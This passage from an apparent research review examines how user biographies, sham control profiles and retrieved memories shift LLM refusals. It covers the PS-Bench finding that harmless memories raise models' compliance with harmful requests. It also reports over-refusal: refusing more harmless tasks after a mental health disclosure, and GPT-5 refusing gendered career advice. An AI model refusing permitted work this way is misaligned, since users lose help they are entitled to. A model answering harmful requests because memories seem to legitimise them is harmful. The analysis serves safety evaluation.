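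Versions of the same task can't always have had the same outcome, because none of Opus's refusal counts (49, 67 and 81) is a multiple of four. The strength of the evidence therefore lies between the two calculations. A test that grouped the versions by their original task would show how strong it is, without new runs.

### A chronic illness or a disability in the same sentence

The disclosure condition has one more sentence than its control, so the disclosure step could come from adding any sentence. Yildirim partly checked this with an ablation, an experiment that swaps or removes one component to see what it contributes. Two further biographies replaced the mental health sentence with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability." These replacements are in the same position as the original and have six and five words, compared with its six.

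This comparison covers only DeepSeek 3.2, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the change from the ordinary biography in percentage points, first for task scores and then for refusals. As before, an asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correction.

| Model and tasks | Mental health: score | Refusals | Chronic condition: score | Refusals | Physical disability: score | Refusals |
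|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmless | −3.6* | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, harmless | −3.8 | +0.6 | −2.3 | −6.2 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, harmless | −5.0* | +2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | −2.9 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −4.6* | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, harmful | +0.9 | +6.2 | +1.2 | −1.7 | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, harmful | −1.5 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.1 |

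Yildirim suggests that some of the shifts may be specific to mental health and not a response to any health-related sentence. Scores on harmless tasks offer some support for this, since they fell further after the mental health sentence than after either alternative in all three models. For DeepSeek, the 3.7-point gap between the mental health and chronic conditions also remained significant after correction in a direct comparison. The pattern does not hold on harmful tasks, where the disability sentence lowered DeepSeek's score more than the mental health sentence did.

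None of the three added sentences changed refusals significantly from the generic biography after correction, so there was no significant change for the ablation to explain. The largest change was a 6.2-point drop in GPT-5.2's refusals on harmless tasks when the user had a chronic condition (corrected p = 0.080).

Even the two asterisks in the mental health column depend on how Yildirim grouped the tests. The same drops, 3.6 points for DeepSeek and 5.0 for Sonnet, appear in the analysis of all eight models, where their corrected p-values are 0.081 and 0.073. In the ablation both are 0.042, because the correction covers three models instead of eight and so multiplies the p-values by less. A reader would conclude from the ablation alone that the mental health sentence has a reliable effect on these two models, and from the main analysis alone that it does not.

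### Scores and refusals that disagree

In several cells of the table, the task score fell without a rise in refusals. After the mental health sentence was added, DeepSeek refused one fewer harmless task than before, but its score still dropped by 3.6 points, so it must have done less well on the tasks it tried.

The relationship between refusals and scores is odder for GPT-5.2. With a chronic condition in the biography, it refused 11 fewer harmless tasks but scored slightly lower. With a mental health condition, it refused 11 more harmful tasks, yet its harm score rose by 0.9 points, when one would expect more refusals to lower it. Without any biography, GPT-5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks but had a harm score of only 10.1%, so it must have made little progress on many of the tasks it did not refuse. Extra refusals among those tasks would barely change the score. Timing may also matter,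 since an agent that refuses late may already have earned credit for earlier steps.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.2's score on harmless tasks fell from 62.3% with no biography to 55.7% with the ordinary biography and 51.9% with the disclosure added. It refused only 8 more tasks with the disclosure than with no biography, which could lower the average by at most 4.5 points. Probably more than half of the 10.4-point drop therefore came from tasks that the agent attempted and did badly. Measuring only refusals would have made GPT-5.2 look nearly unaffected by the biography on harmless tasks, but its loss of usefulness was the third largest of the eight models, after Opus and Haiku.

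If a biography made a model more cautious, that would explain extra refusals, but not why an agent that accepts a harmless job finishes less of it. The biography may distract the model a little, as padding did at far greater lengths, but Yildirim's data can't confirm that.

### What else the biography brings with it

Yildirim chose a dull job and common hobbies to keep sensitive traits out of the control. This works well for the disclosure step, but the biography step still combines several possible causes. The ordinary biography describes a particular user with a job, a team and enough money to travel, and a model may act on any of those details. The heading and lead-in line could also have an effect. Without a run that includes only the heading and lead-in line, there is no way to tell which part raised Opus's refusals by 10.2 points.

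The heading and the lead-in line can't explain the disclosure step, because both biographies have them, but the position of the mental health sentence might. It comes last, directly before the lead-in line, where the generic biography has a sentence about travel. A model could give it more weight there than in the middle of the biography. None of the experiments varied its position.

The alternative sentences in the ablation address length, but all of them disclose something about health. The ablation lacks a neutral sentence of the same form, such as "I have a small vegetable garden." Without one, a reader can't tell whether a small shift after the mental health sentence comes from its content or from adding any personal remark at the end.

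*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) used a more closely matched control. It posed 50 questions, including one about coping with depression caused by chronic pain, in three versions. In one the user mentioned no identity, in another they said they were straight, and in the third they disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity in a sentence of equivalent structure. Three runs of each version gave 450 responses. Neither disclosure led to avoidance, the nearest thing to refusal in the study, but the answers explicitly acknowledged the user's identity 39 times in the LGBTQIA+ version and only twice in the straight one. Because the two disclosures had the same form, the presence of an extra sentence can't explain that gap. Yildirim's main comparison can't rule out that explanation, because its control has no sentence in that place.

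The study also used only one job, one set of hobbies, and one mental health sentence. A model could react differently to "condition" than to "I have clinical depression," a more direct phrasing that Yildirim names as future work. With only one wording, the effect of disclosing a mental health condition can't be separated from the effect of those six words. The setup also differs from how most products work. Yildirim put the biography in the user's message, whereas a deployed assistant may keep such facts in a memory store and insert them elsewhere, under its own instructions.

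### Explanations the experiment leaves open

Stigma motivated the study, but Yildirim does not attribute the results to it. The paper offers three interpretations. The model, or the safety system around it, may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter rules. A keyword may trigger a separate filter, regardless of what the sentence means. Or the biography may compete with the task for influence, so that the instructions carry a different weight than they would alone.

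These explanations lead to different predictions. If a filter reacts to the words "mental health," it should also react to a user who writes "I work for a mental health charity," which discloses no condition. If the added text merely makes the model give less weight to the task, the sentence about the vegetable garden should raise refusals as much as the one about the mental health condition. If models become more protective of vulnerable users, mentioning a chronic illness or a disability should also raise refusals.

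The ablation provides weak evidence against the vulnerability idea. Across the three models, mentioning a chronic condition or a disability lowered refusals on harmless tasks in five of six cases and left them unchanged in the sixth. On harmful tasks, refusals rose in five of six cases. None of these changes survived correction, so they may be noise. Yildirim also did not run the alternative sentences on Opus or Haiku, the most relevant models here because their refusals on harmless tasks rose most at the disclosure step.

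## Why an irrelevant biography is not inert

The main objection to sham profiles is that a model can infer things the text doesn't mention, such as the user's age, politics or intentions, even from a biography as plain as Yildirim's. Details that look irrelevant to the request may still shape these inferences. If the inferences change the model's refusals, the sham profile has its own effect, and the user-specific remainder is the difference between the effects of two sets of inferences.

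### Football fans and GPT-3.5

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They opened each conversation with a short introduction from the user, followed by a sensitive request. They tested only GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions, in sets of five paragraphs of five sentences each. Each set described one kind of person: a liberal or conservative, a man or woman, a member of one of four ethnic groups or three age groups, or a fan of one of the 32 National Football League (NFL) teams.

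Thirty of the requests asked for left-leaning political proposals and 30 for right-leaning ones. Another 45 asked for information that OpenAI's policies restricted, such as how to get hold of someone's medical records. Li and her co-authors kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some but not all of 22 sample personas. Typical requests would probably show smaller differences than these borderline ones. Each group made each request 50 times, ten times per introduction. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer addressed the request, so a polite change of subject counted as a refusal.

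GPT-3.5 refused political requests much more often when they conflicted with the user's stated politics. It refused 76% of right-leaning requests from liberals and 44% from conservatives. It refused 68% of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals. When asked for a policy to arm all teachers, it refused liberals 37 times out of 50 and never refused conservatives.

Those users declared their politics, so the model had nothing to infer. For users who didn't, the researchers built a score from the pattern of refusals. Let r(q) be the list of refusal rates for persona q, with one entry per request, and let r(C) and r(L) be the average lists for the declared conservatives and liberals. Then:

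conservatism of q = corr(r(q), r(C)) − corr(r(q), r(L))

A higher score means GPT-3.5 treated the persona more like a declared conservative. Older personas scored higher than younger ones, men higher than women, and White personas higher than Black ones, in line with American voting patterns.

The score also varied by football team. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the higher its personas scored (correlation 0.42, p = 0.02). In New York and Los Angeles, which each have two teams, the team with the more Republican fans scored higher, so the pattern isn't purely geographic. But the correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between teams.

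Politics also can't explain the result in the paper's title. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than any other team's fans on all three kinds of request. Their refusal rate was higher than that of Philadelphia Eagles fans by 10 percentage points on left-leaning requests, 7 on right-leaning ones and 5 on requests for restricted information. If the model had inferred that Chargers fans were liberal, it should have refused them less often on the left-leaning requests.

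Chance is a plausible explanation for the Chargers result. One of 32 teams has to come out highest, and each team had only five introductions, so a single odd introduction could raise all three rates together. The introductions also included more than a team. One example persona, Sarah, is a Vikings fan from the Midwest, so the model also gets a gender and a region.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the choice of introductions mattered by comparing two sets written from the same instructions for Black users, and two for White users. Refusal rates differed significantly between sets describing the same group for restricted information, but not for political requests. This weakens some of the study's other findings, such as that GPT-3.5 refused restricted information to women more often than to men. That comparison used one set of five women and one set of five men, and even sets describing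 the same group can differ.

Adding any introduction also changed how GPT-3.5 refused. With one, it gave fewer stock refusals containing phrases like "I'm sorry" and tended to steer the conversation elsewhere, but it did not refuse less often overall. A tester who counted only total refusals would conclude that the introduction had no effect.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated the football test on a newer model. More recently, Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of an open model to prefer teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states, then asked both about politics. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both copies' answers differed from the original model's, but they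 resembled each other and had no clear political lean. This is not a replication, because the preferences belonged to the model and not to a user, but it does show that human stereotypes are a poor guide to how a detail will change a model's answers.

*Framing the Narrative* is the closest test of user biographies on recent models. It put one or two sentences giving the user's race, gender, age, education and political leaning before questions from national election surveys. The table shows how often three models declined to answer on the first attempt.

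| Model | Liberal user | Ideologically neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

Models differed in how often they refused the neutral user, whom a tester would probably choose as a harmless control. Llama 3.1 8B refused that user almost as often as the conservative one, Llama 4 Scout fell in between, and Haiku refused the neutral user least. Refusals also varied with race, so removing politics from the biography would not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most (43%), while Haiku refused White users most (22.0%).

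These were refusals to give an opinion on a survey question, which is very different from refusing to help with fraud. User attributes also had little effect on many models. GPT-6 Luna declined 2.4% of the questions, and no attribute changed its rate by more than 5 percentage points. Most of the open-weight models declined less than 1%.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found something similar with a different task, in which the model completed sentence openings such as "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". For 706 of these openings, the model completed the text under some stated user identities and not under others. Some of that variation is probably the run-to-run noise that Larsen measured, but noise alone would not explain why, within this subset, refusal rates differed so sharply between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White (p < 0.001).

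### Where the guesses are stored

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a trait such as the user's gender from those numbers. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, used this approach on several open models and found that the models' implicit inferences about the user correspond to particular directions in the activations, meaning weighted combinations of the numbers.

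Ordinary details are enough to shift these readings. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 invented dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. They applied the probes to users who mentioned only a name, a job or something they liked. When a user mentioned a job, the gender reading closely tracked the share of US workers in that job who are women, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading tracked wages less closely, at 0.40 to 0.70. Yildirim's "project coordinator" probably also shifts a model's gender and class readings, although the biography states neither.

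Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether such cues change answers. They put a user's favorite sports in GPT-5's system prompt, presented as memories from earlier conversations, and asked it to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation for the user. GPT-5 chose the male occupation 82.7% of the time when the sports were associated with men and 62.5% when they were associated with women. The sports caused no refusals, but when users stated their gender by asking for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

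*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* connects these internal readings to refusal. It sorts user traits into four types (knowledge, intent, emotion and belief), each with subcategories. Each trait occupies a low-dimensional subspace, a small group of directions that together capture its variations, and the traits do not reduce to one general "user" direction.

If h is the list of activations and v is a vector of length one in such a subspace, the projection h·v measures how far the activations point along v. These projections predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts. The researchers also intervened along these directions, which shifted the profile that the model inferred for the user. Such interventions usually replace h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the size of the change.

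The abstract does not report that the interventions changed refusals, so the evidence for a causal link is weaker than the word "modulate" in the title suggests. A request for a bomb recipe implies bad intentions, but the model would refuse it whatever it inferred about the user, so inferred intent could predict refusals without causing them. If the link is causal, intent is the trait testers should worry about most, because an innocent and seemingly irrelevant hobby such as target shooting can suggest bad intent when the request concerns weapons.

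A model can infer traits of the user even from a prompt with no biography. *What Gives You Away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied probes to Llama-3.2-3B and found that the model read the sender of a neutral question as male, with a score of 0.94 out of 1. Adding one emoji flipped the reading to female in 15% of the relevant messages. In one example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence. With an emoji, the reading became female and the answer offered more reassurance about anxiety. Pushing the activations back toward male removed that framing. This is a single case on a small model. Other edits, such as switching from American to British spelling or writing "I am" for "I'm", had almost no effect.

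In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) make a similar argument about questionnaires that measure models' political bias. They collected 30,990 responses from six leading models, changing only who the asker claimed to be, and concluded that a standard audit partly measures how the model accommodates the person it infers is asking. The no-context baseline in a refusal test has the same weakness, because it shows how a model treats its default user, who may differ from one model to the next.

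### Guesses from three facts

How much a model will make up about a user depends heavily on the task. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) invented 150 people with 15 attributes each and gave 12 models three facts about each person, typically a job and a hobby or two. The system prompt told the models to be specific and personalized. The models did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's home.

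A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user from the answers and sorted each into one of four categories. Grounded claims restate the facts, and reasonable claims go one common-sense step beyond them. Stereotype claims rely on what people in the user's group or job are supposedly like, and fabricated claims have no basis. Stereotype and fabricated claims together count as over-inference. Opus agreed with a human annotator on 89.8% of a sample of 400 claims.

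Every model over-inferred, at rates from 35.1% of claims (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 48.7% (Qwen3-8B). Outright fabrication averaged 31.1% and stereotyping 10.5%. The rates are high partly because the tasks demand invention, and the judge counted even claims that the task required. Over-inference was 57.8% when the model had to describe the user's home and 27.0% when it had to choose a gift. Refusal tests rarely ask a model to describe the user, so these rates can't be assumed to carry over to a model that reads a sham profile before deciding whether to refuse. The study did not measure refusals.

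A third of its people fit common stereotypes, a third defied them, and a third had no obvious stereotype. This neutral group is the most useful for sham profiles because it resembles the bland person a tester would invent for a control. The models' over-inference was almost as high for neutral people (43.9%) as for stereotypical ones (44.8%). It was lower, at 37.0%, for people who defied stereotypes, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights competitively.

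Asking a model what it infers from a sham profile would probably understate how much the model reads into it. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Incorrect may be a looser standard than unsupported, but the models were clearly more careful when listing their inferences than when doing a task. Self-reports were also a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B flagged the smallest share of its own claims as over-inference, but the judge flagged a larger share of Qwen3-8B's claims than of any other model's.

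Guesses can also accumulate if the system saves them. In a pilot with two people, GPT-5.5 updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation, and the number of inferred attributes grew from an average of 18.5 to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions favored keeping old entries, so growth was expected. Still, a tester who leaves memory on between runs may end up testing a much longer profile than the one they wrote.

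### What one sham profile measures

Suppose that the effects of different parts of a prompt add up, which earlier results show is only an approximation. Let a be the effect of describing any person at all, s the effect of what the model infers from a particular sham profile, and u the effect of what it takes from the real one. Then:

R(sham) = R(none) + a + s

R(real) = R(none) + a + u

R(real) − R(sham) = u − s

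The user-specific remainder equals u only if s is zero. If the remainder is zero, u and s are equal, either because neither profile's details affect refusals or because both change refusals by the same amount. A tester with only one sham profile can't tell which. They also can't separate a from s, so a rise in refusals under the sham profile could come from its details or from the presence of any profile.

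The survey refusals in *Framing the Narrative* show how a single control could mislead. If the conservative user is the real profile and the neutral user is the sham, the remainder on Llama 3.1 8B is 1.3 points, and a tester might conclude that the user's politics hardly affect refusals. With the liberal user as the sham, the remainder is 13.4 points. On Haiku 5.5, the neutral sham leaves the larger remainder, 13.6 points compared with 9.3 for the liberal sham.

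An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, liberal and conservative users had similar overall refusal rates on restricted information (p = 0.18), which the researchers took to mean that politics affects only political requests. But their analysis also shows a strong interaction between politics and the individual request (p < 0.01), so politics did affect refusals of restricted information, by different amounts or in different directions depending on the request. A null result for a sham profile also needs to be checked request by request.

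Sham profiles are still useful, since several of the models above barely reacted to who the user was. But a tester needs several shams with different jobs, places and interests, because comparing them shows how much refusals vary when only supposedly irrelevant details change. A later section considers how many shams to use.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) used this kind of baseline, though it assigned the personas to the model and not to the user. It compared the spread of refusal rates within each of 12 categories of persona, such as professions and political figures, with the spread among a group of control personas, which a single control could not have provided. Four categories varied more than the controls for GPT-4, and all 12 did for a Mistral model.

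## Retrieved memories and harmful requests

Yildirim's biographies and the football introductions stayed the same whatever the user asked for. Many assistants instead store facts from past conversations and insert the few most similar to each new request. This makes a placebo harder to choose, because irrelevant text doesn't resemble the request as the retrieved facts do.

Guo and colleagues tested what retrieved memories do to harmful requests. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, measures attack success rather than refusals.

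### Intent legitimation

Guo and colleagues call the problem intent legitimation. Harmless memories lead the model to infer an innocent purpose behind a harmful request, so it answers one it would otherwise refuse. Their example is Audrey, an invented user who likes hiking. A model without memories refuses one of her requests, while a model that has retrieved her hiking memories treats it as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, Audrey's memories raised attack success from 1.4% to 5.8%.

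The memories in this scenario are true, and nobody planted them to get around the model's safety training.

The claim is about what the memories contain, so testing it requires a control with irrelevant ones.

### Five memory systems and five models

PS-Bench has 750 harmful requests, most of them from five existing safety benchmarks. Seven categories (hate speech, self-harm, medical, financial, abuse, unethical behavior and sexual content) have 100 requests each, and the eighth, privacy, has 50. The ten users come from LoCoMo, a dataset of long conversations spread over many sessions. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) processed these conversations and retrieved three memories for each request. An automatic judge labeled the answers, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

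The table gives attack success averaged over the eight categories.

| Model | Frame-only baseline | Lowest with memories | Highest with memories | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) | 10.0 to 14.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) | 8.1 to 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) | 5.3 to 13.6 |
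| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) | 12.4 to 21.9 |

Average attack success rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The paper's headline increase of 15.8% to 243.7% is relative to the baseline. Attack success did not rise in every category, however. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 52% of the abuse requests at baseline, and four of the five memory systems lowered that rate.

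The baselines are less precise than the rates with memories. Each rate with memories averages ten users, but every baseline rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 100 or 50, which suggests that each model answered each request once. GPT-4o-mini's baseline is 23.1% in most of the paper and 19.0% in one appendix table, a difference larger than the increase with Mem0.

PS-Bench also has no harmless requests, and Guo and colleagues do not report refusal rates. Their results therefore can't show whether memories made the models more willing to answer in general, or only worse at recognizing harmful requests.

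*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory also affects newer models. Attack success on PS-Bench rose from 0% without memory to 11.2–14.0% with it for GPT-5.1, from 0% to 17.5–22.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 2.0% to 8.3–11.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. This study had no irrelevant-memory control either.

Zhang and colleagues' baselines may not be comparable with their rates with memory. They report a rate of 2.5% for GPT-4o-mini without memory, far below the 23.1% in the original paper, yet their rates with A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS match the original ones to the decimal. They used a different judge, so independent runs would rarely agree so closely. If they took those three rates from the original paper and measured only the baseline themselves, the gap for GPT-4o-mini would reflect both the effect of memories and the difference between judges.

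### What the frame-only baseline leaves in

The PS-Bench prompt instructs the model to reply in a natural, spoken tone and, where appropriate, to use memories or details of the user's personality. The frame-only baseline uses the same template, so the comparison removes the effect of the tone instruction. It can't remove the effect of the instruction to use memories, because the baseline prompt contains none.

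Guo and colleagues did not test the requests without the template, so the template's effect is unknown. If its spoken tone alone raised attack success, the increases in the table would understate the effect of the whole personalized prompt.

Guo and colleagues fixed the number of memories at three to limit the effect of long contexts, but memory length varies widely between systems. For one message, in which Audrey is suicidal and asks for a method, Mem0 retrieved three short lines, while A-Mem retrieved entries that also had descriptions, keywords and tags. Mem0 raised attack success least in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its more abstract memories, although elsewhere they describe MemOS's memories as abstracted and Mem0's as sparse records. Mem0 may instead have had a smaller effect because it added less text, but they do not report memory lengths.

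In Mem0's three lines, the user would look at a tip, had learned lots of techniques, and advised against staying in one's comfort zone. None of this seems to excuse the request. Yet with Mem0, DeepSeek-V3.2's attack success rate on self-harm requests rose from 1.0% to 20.4%. One example can't show how typical such memories are, but it makes it plausible that part of the rise came from having memories in the prompt, whatever their content. Three irrelevant memories of the same length, in the same template, would have tested this directly.

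### Irrelevant memories in other experiments

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) includes that control but measures a different outcome, how often an assistant leaves out information that the user needs for a decision. The researchers added either lines about the user's traits or three irrelevant lines of matching length. They predicted that the irrelevant lines would have no effect, but were wrong for two of the five models. Gemini's omission rate rose from 16% with no memory to 28% with the irrelevant lines, and GLM's rose from 9% to 14%. The trait lines raised Gemini's rate by another 10 points, so more than half of its total rise appeared with the irrelevant lines alone.

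Irrelevant memory had less effect in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which measured which news outlets six models cited. A memory about houseplants produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes, while some memories about the user shifted citations by 35 to 37 points compared with the houseplant memory. The confidence intervals for the houseplant memory still include shifts of about 7 points, as large as GPT-4o-mini's biggest rise in PS-Bench.

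An irrelevant profile can also change what a system stores. In an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agent saved a note about this. The researchers then measured how often agents with such notes took risky actions without checking. Starting the memory file with about 1,200 characters on unrelated interests, such as gardening, changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most 5 points.

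In a separate test with profiles of up to 2,300 characters, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 80.1% to 52.8%, as fewer of its notes stated a standing rule. Those that did were about as harmful as before. A tester who adds a sham memory before the system writes its own may therefore change the real memories.

### Memories on a single theme

The best evidence in PS-Bench that memory content matters comes from changing the subject of the memories while keeping their number at three. The five themes were irritability, depression, disease, financial trouble and loneliness. For each theme, Guo and colleagues picked the two users whose personalities conflicted with it least, and a language model wrote five extra conversations for each user. The conversations contained nothing harmful, and the harmful requests stayed the same.

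In the reported results for GPT-4o with LDAgent, attack success rose mainly when the theme of earlier conversations matched the harm category of the request, such as money trouble and financial crime. It stayed level or fell in other categories. Those categories therefore act as a control, because the user, template, number of memories and store size are the same and only the fit between theme and request differs. If a longer history were enough to make the model comply more often, attack success would rise in every category.

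The control is weaker than it looks because the system retrieves memories by their similarity to the request. When a request has nothing to do with money, LDAgent probably doesn't retrieve the new conversations about money. If so, the non-matching categories test only the effect of storing irrelevant memories, not of the model reading them.

It is also unclear what "level" means here. Guo and colleagues say they measured changes from the frame-only baseline, but across the themed histories, attack success in every category was at least 10 points above that baseline. It rose by 19.1 points for sexual content and 14.0 for unethical behavior, although neither category obviously matches most of the themes. Compared with LDAgent's ordinary memories, however, the two categories fell by 1.5 and 3.9 points, which fits "level" much better. If that was the comparison, memories of any kind raised attack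 success in every category, and a matching theme added to the rise in its own category. An irrelevant-memory control would help to explain the general rise.

Themed histories hardly changed the average rate when privacy is left out. Across six combinations of model and memory system, it differed from the average with ordinary memories by −0.7 to +1.4 percentage points. Some of the published averages, which include privacy, rise more. For GPT-4o with A-Mem, the average rose from 24.5% to 28.5%, but 2.8 of those 4.0 points come from privacy, where the rate rose from 7.4% to 29.8%.

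The jump in privacy rates probably has another cause. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues put invented addresses and phone numbers into the histories, and most of the privacy rates in the themed runs are identical to those from that test. An assistant can leak an address only if it has one, so these rates measure what the memory contains as well as how readily the model reveals it.

### Requests written for one user

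Guo and colleagues also had a language model write 1,986 harmful requests that fit details of the users' lives, such as their trips and possessions. They argue that memories do more damage when the request suits the person making it. The results support this for Qwen3-235B, where memories added an average of 14.1 points on the tailored requests and 10.6 on the ordinary ones, but not for GPT-4o-mini, where the increases were 5.3 and 5.7 points.

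The rates also varied by user. They were among the highest for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant emotionally, and among the lowest for Evan, who mostly talks about daily routines. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk, but most of the gap between these two users was present without memories. With no memories in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 43.4% of Deborah's requests and 19.8% of Evan's. With memories, the rates were 50.7% and 19.8%. Most of the gap therefore came from the wording of the requests, which a language model had written separately for each user. Pairing Deborah's requests with Evan's memories would show how much the memories contributed.

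### The number of memories

A further test varied how many memories GPT-4o-mini received. Attack success rose steadily with the number.

| Memory system | No memories | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAgent | 23.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| MemOS | 23.1% | 26.4% | 28.7% | 29.4% | 31.9% |

This test cannot separate the effects of text length and content, because each extra memory changes both. Later memories are also less relevant, since the system retrieves the closest matches first. With LDAgent, the first memory added 1.9 points and the last five together added 1.0. The later memories may have added less because they were less relevant, or because each additional line of any text has a smaller effect.

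With LDAgent, attack success on self-harm requests rose from 16.0% without memories to 27.4% with ten, while on abuse requests it fell from 52.0% to 47.2%. These opposite changes are some evidence that prompt length alone does not explain the results. To separate the effect of the memories' content from the effect of the amount of text, a tester could keep the prompt at ten memories of fixed length and vary how many are real.

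Adding a description of the user's personality raised attack success by a further 5.6 points with LDAgent and 6.7 with MemOS, but this comparison has the same problem because the description also made the prompt longer.

### Activations inside the model

To support their explanation, Guo and colleagues collected Qwen3-8B's activations for clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, then found the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Harmful requests lay at one end and harmless ones at the other, so the researchers treat this direction as a measure of harmful intent. The harmful PS-Bench requests lay near the harmful end without memories, but moved toward the harmless end when A-Mem added memories.

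Intent legitimation would predict this shift, but so would other explanations. The memories are harmless text, so a prompt that contains them may look more harmless on average even if the model interprets the request the same way. Guo and colleagues did not run the same analysis with filler text or irrelevant memories. If three lines about houseplants moved the requests just as far, the shift would be weak evidence that the user's apparent motives mattered. They also do not report whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones the model went on to answer.

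### A reminder about memories

Guo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. Before the model answers, their system uses a separate prompt to have a language model flag any memories that might make the request seem legitimate. The system uses another prompt to generate a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse unsafe requests, and inserts it alongside the memories. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average attack success.

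| Memory system | With memories | With memories and reminder | Points added by memories | Points removed by reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 6.5 | 5.5 |

They conclude that intent legitimation is a major source of the harm, since countering it largely restored safety. But with MemOS and MemU, the reminder brought attack success below the 23.1% baseline, so it must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories. The drop below baseline was larger on the requests written for individual users. There, A-Mem's memories raised GPT-4o-mini's average attack success from 28.4% to 35.4%, and the reminder cut it to 15.5%, a drop almost three times as large as the increase. Attack success fell below the individual baseline for all ten users.

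This is because the instructions for writing the reminder list harmful, illegal and unethical requests, among others, and require the model to refuse them before doing anything else. Safety instructions like this can sharply raise refusals even in prompts that contain no memories.

The reminder depends little on whether the memories are relevant. The flagging step returns an empty list only if the request is harmless and no memory supports it even indirectly, so a harmful request should nearly always trigger the reminder. In one example, a user who does pottery asked how to rewire a kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. The system flagged all three retrieved memories, which were about hiking, biking and camping.

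The study did not test the reminder without memories. If the reminder lowered attack success as much on the frame-only baseline, its success would not show what the memories had done. Testing harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the reminder also causes needless refusals. The study measures usefulness only by how well the systems answer questions about past conversations. On those questions, the scores for MemOS and MemU changed little, while A-Mem's overall score fell from 30.0 to 21.2.

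### Memory that builds up

PS-Bench tests each user's memory at one moment. It is harder to measure whether an assistant becomes less safe as its memory grows, because the messages it receives also change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, as the company approached collapse. Safety violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

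To isolate the memory, they replayed the first ℓ interactions, froze the resulting memory, and tested it on a fixed set of 40 messages. They repeated this every 200 interactions. Since the test messages never changed, they could not cause a rising trend. Each message also went to the same model without memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted a violation as memory-induced if it met three conditions:

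- the answer with memory was unsafe
- the answer without memory was safe
- the unsafe content matched something the system had retrieved

The measure, q(ℓ), is the share of test messages that met all three criteria. It covers violations such as revealing one patient's details to another or making unauthorized promises, not refusals.

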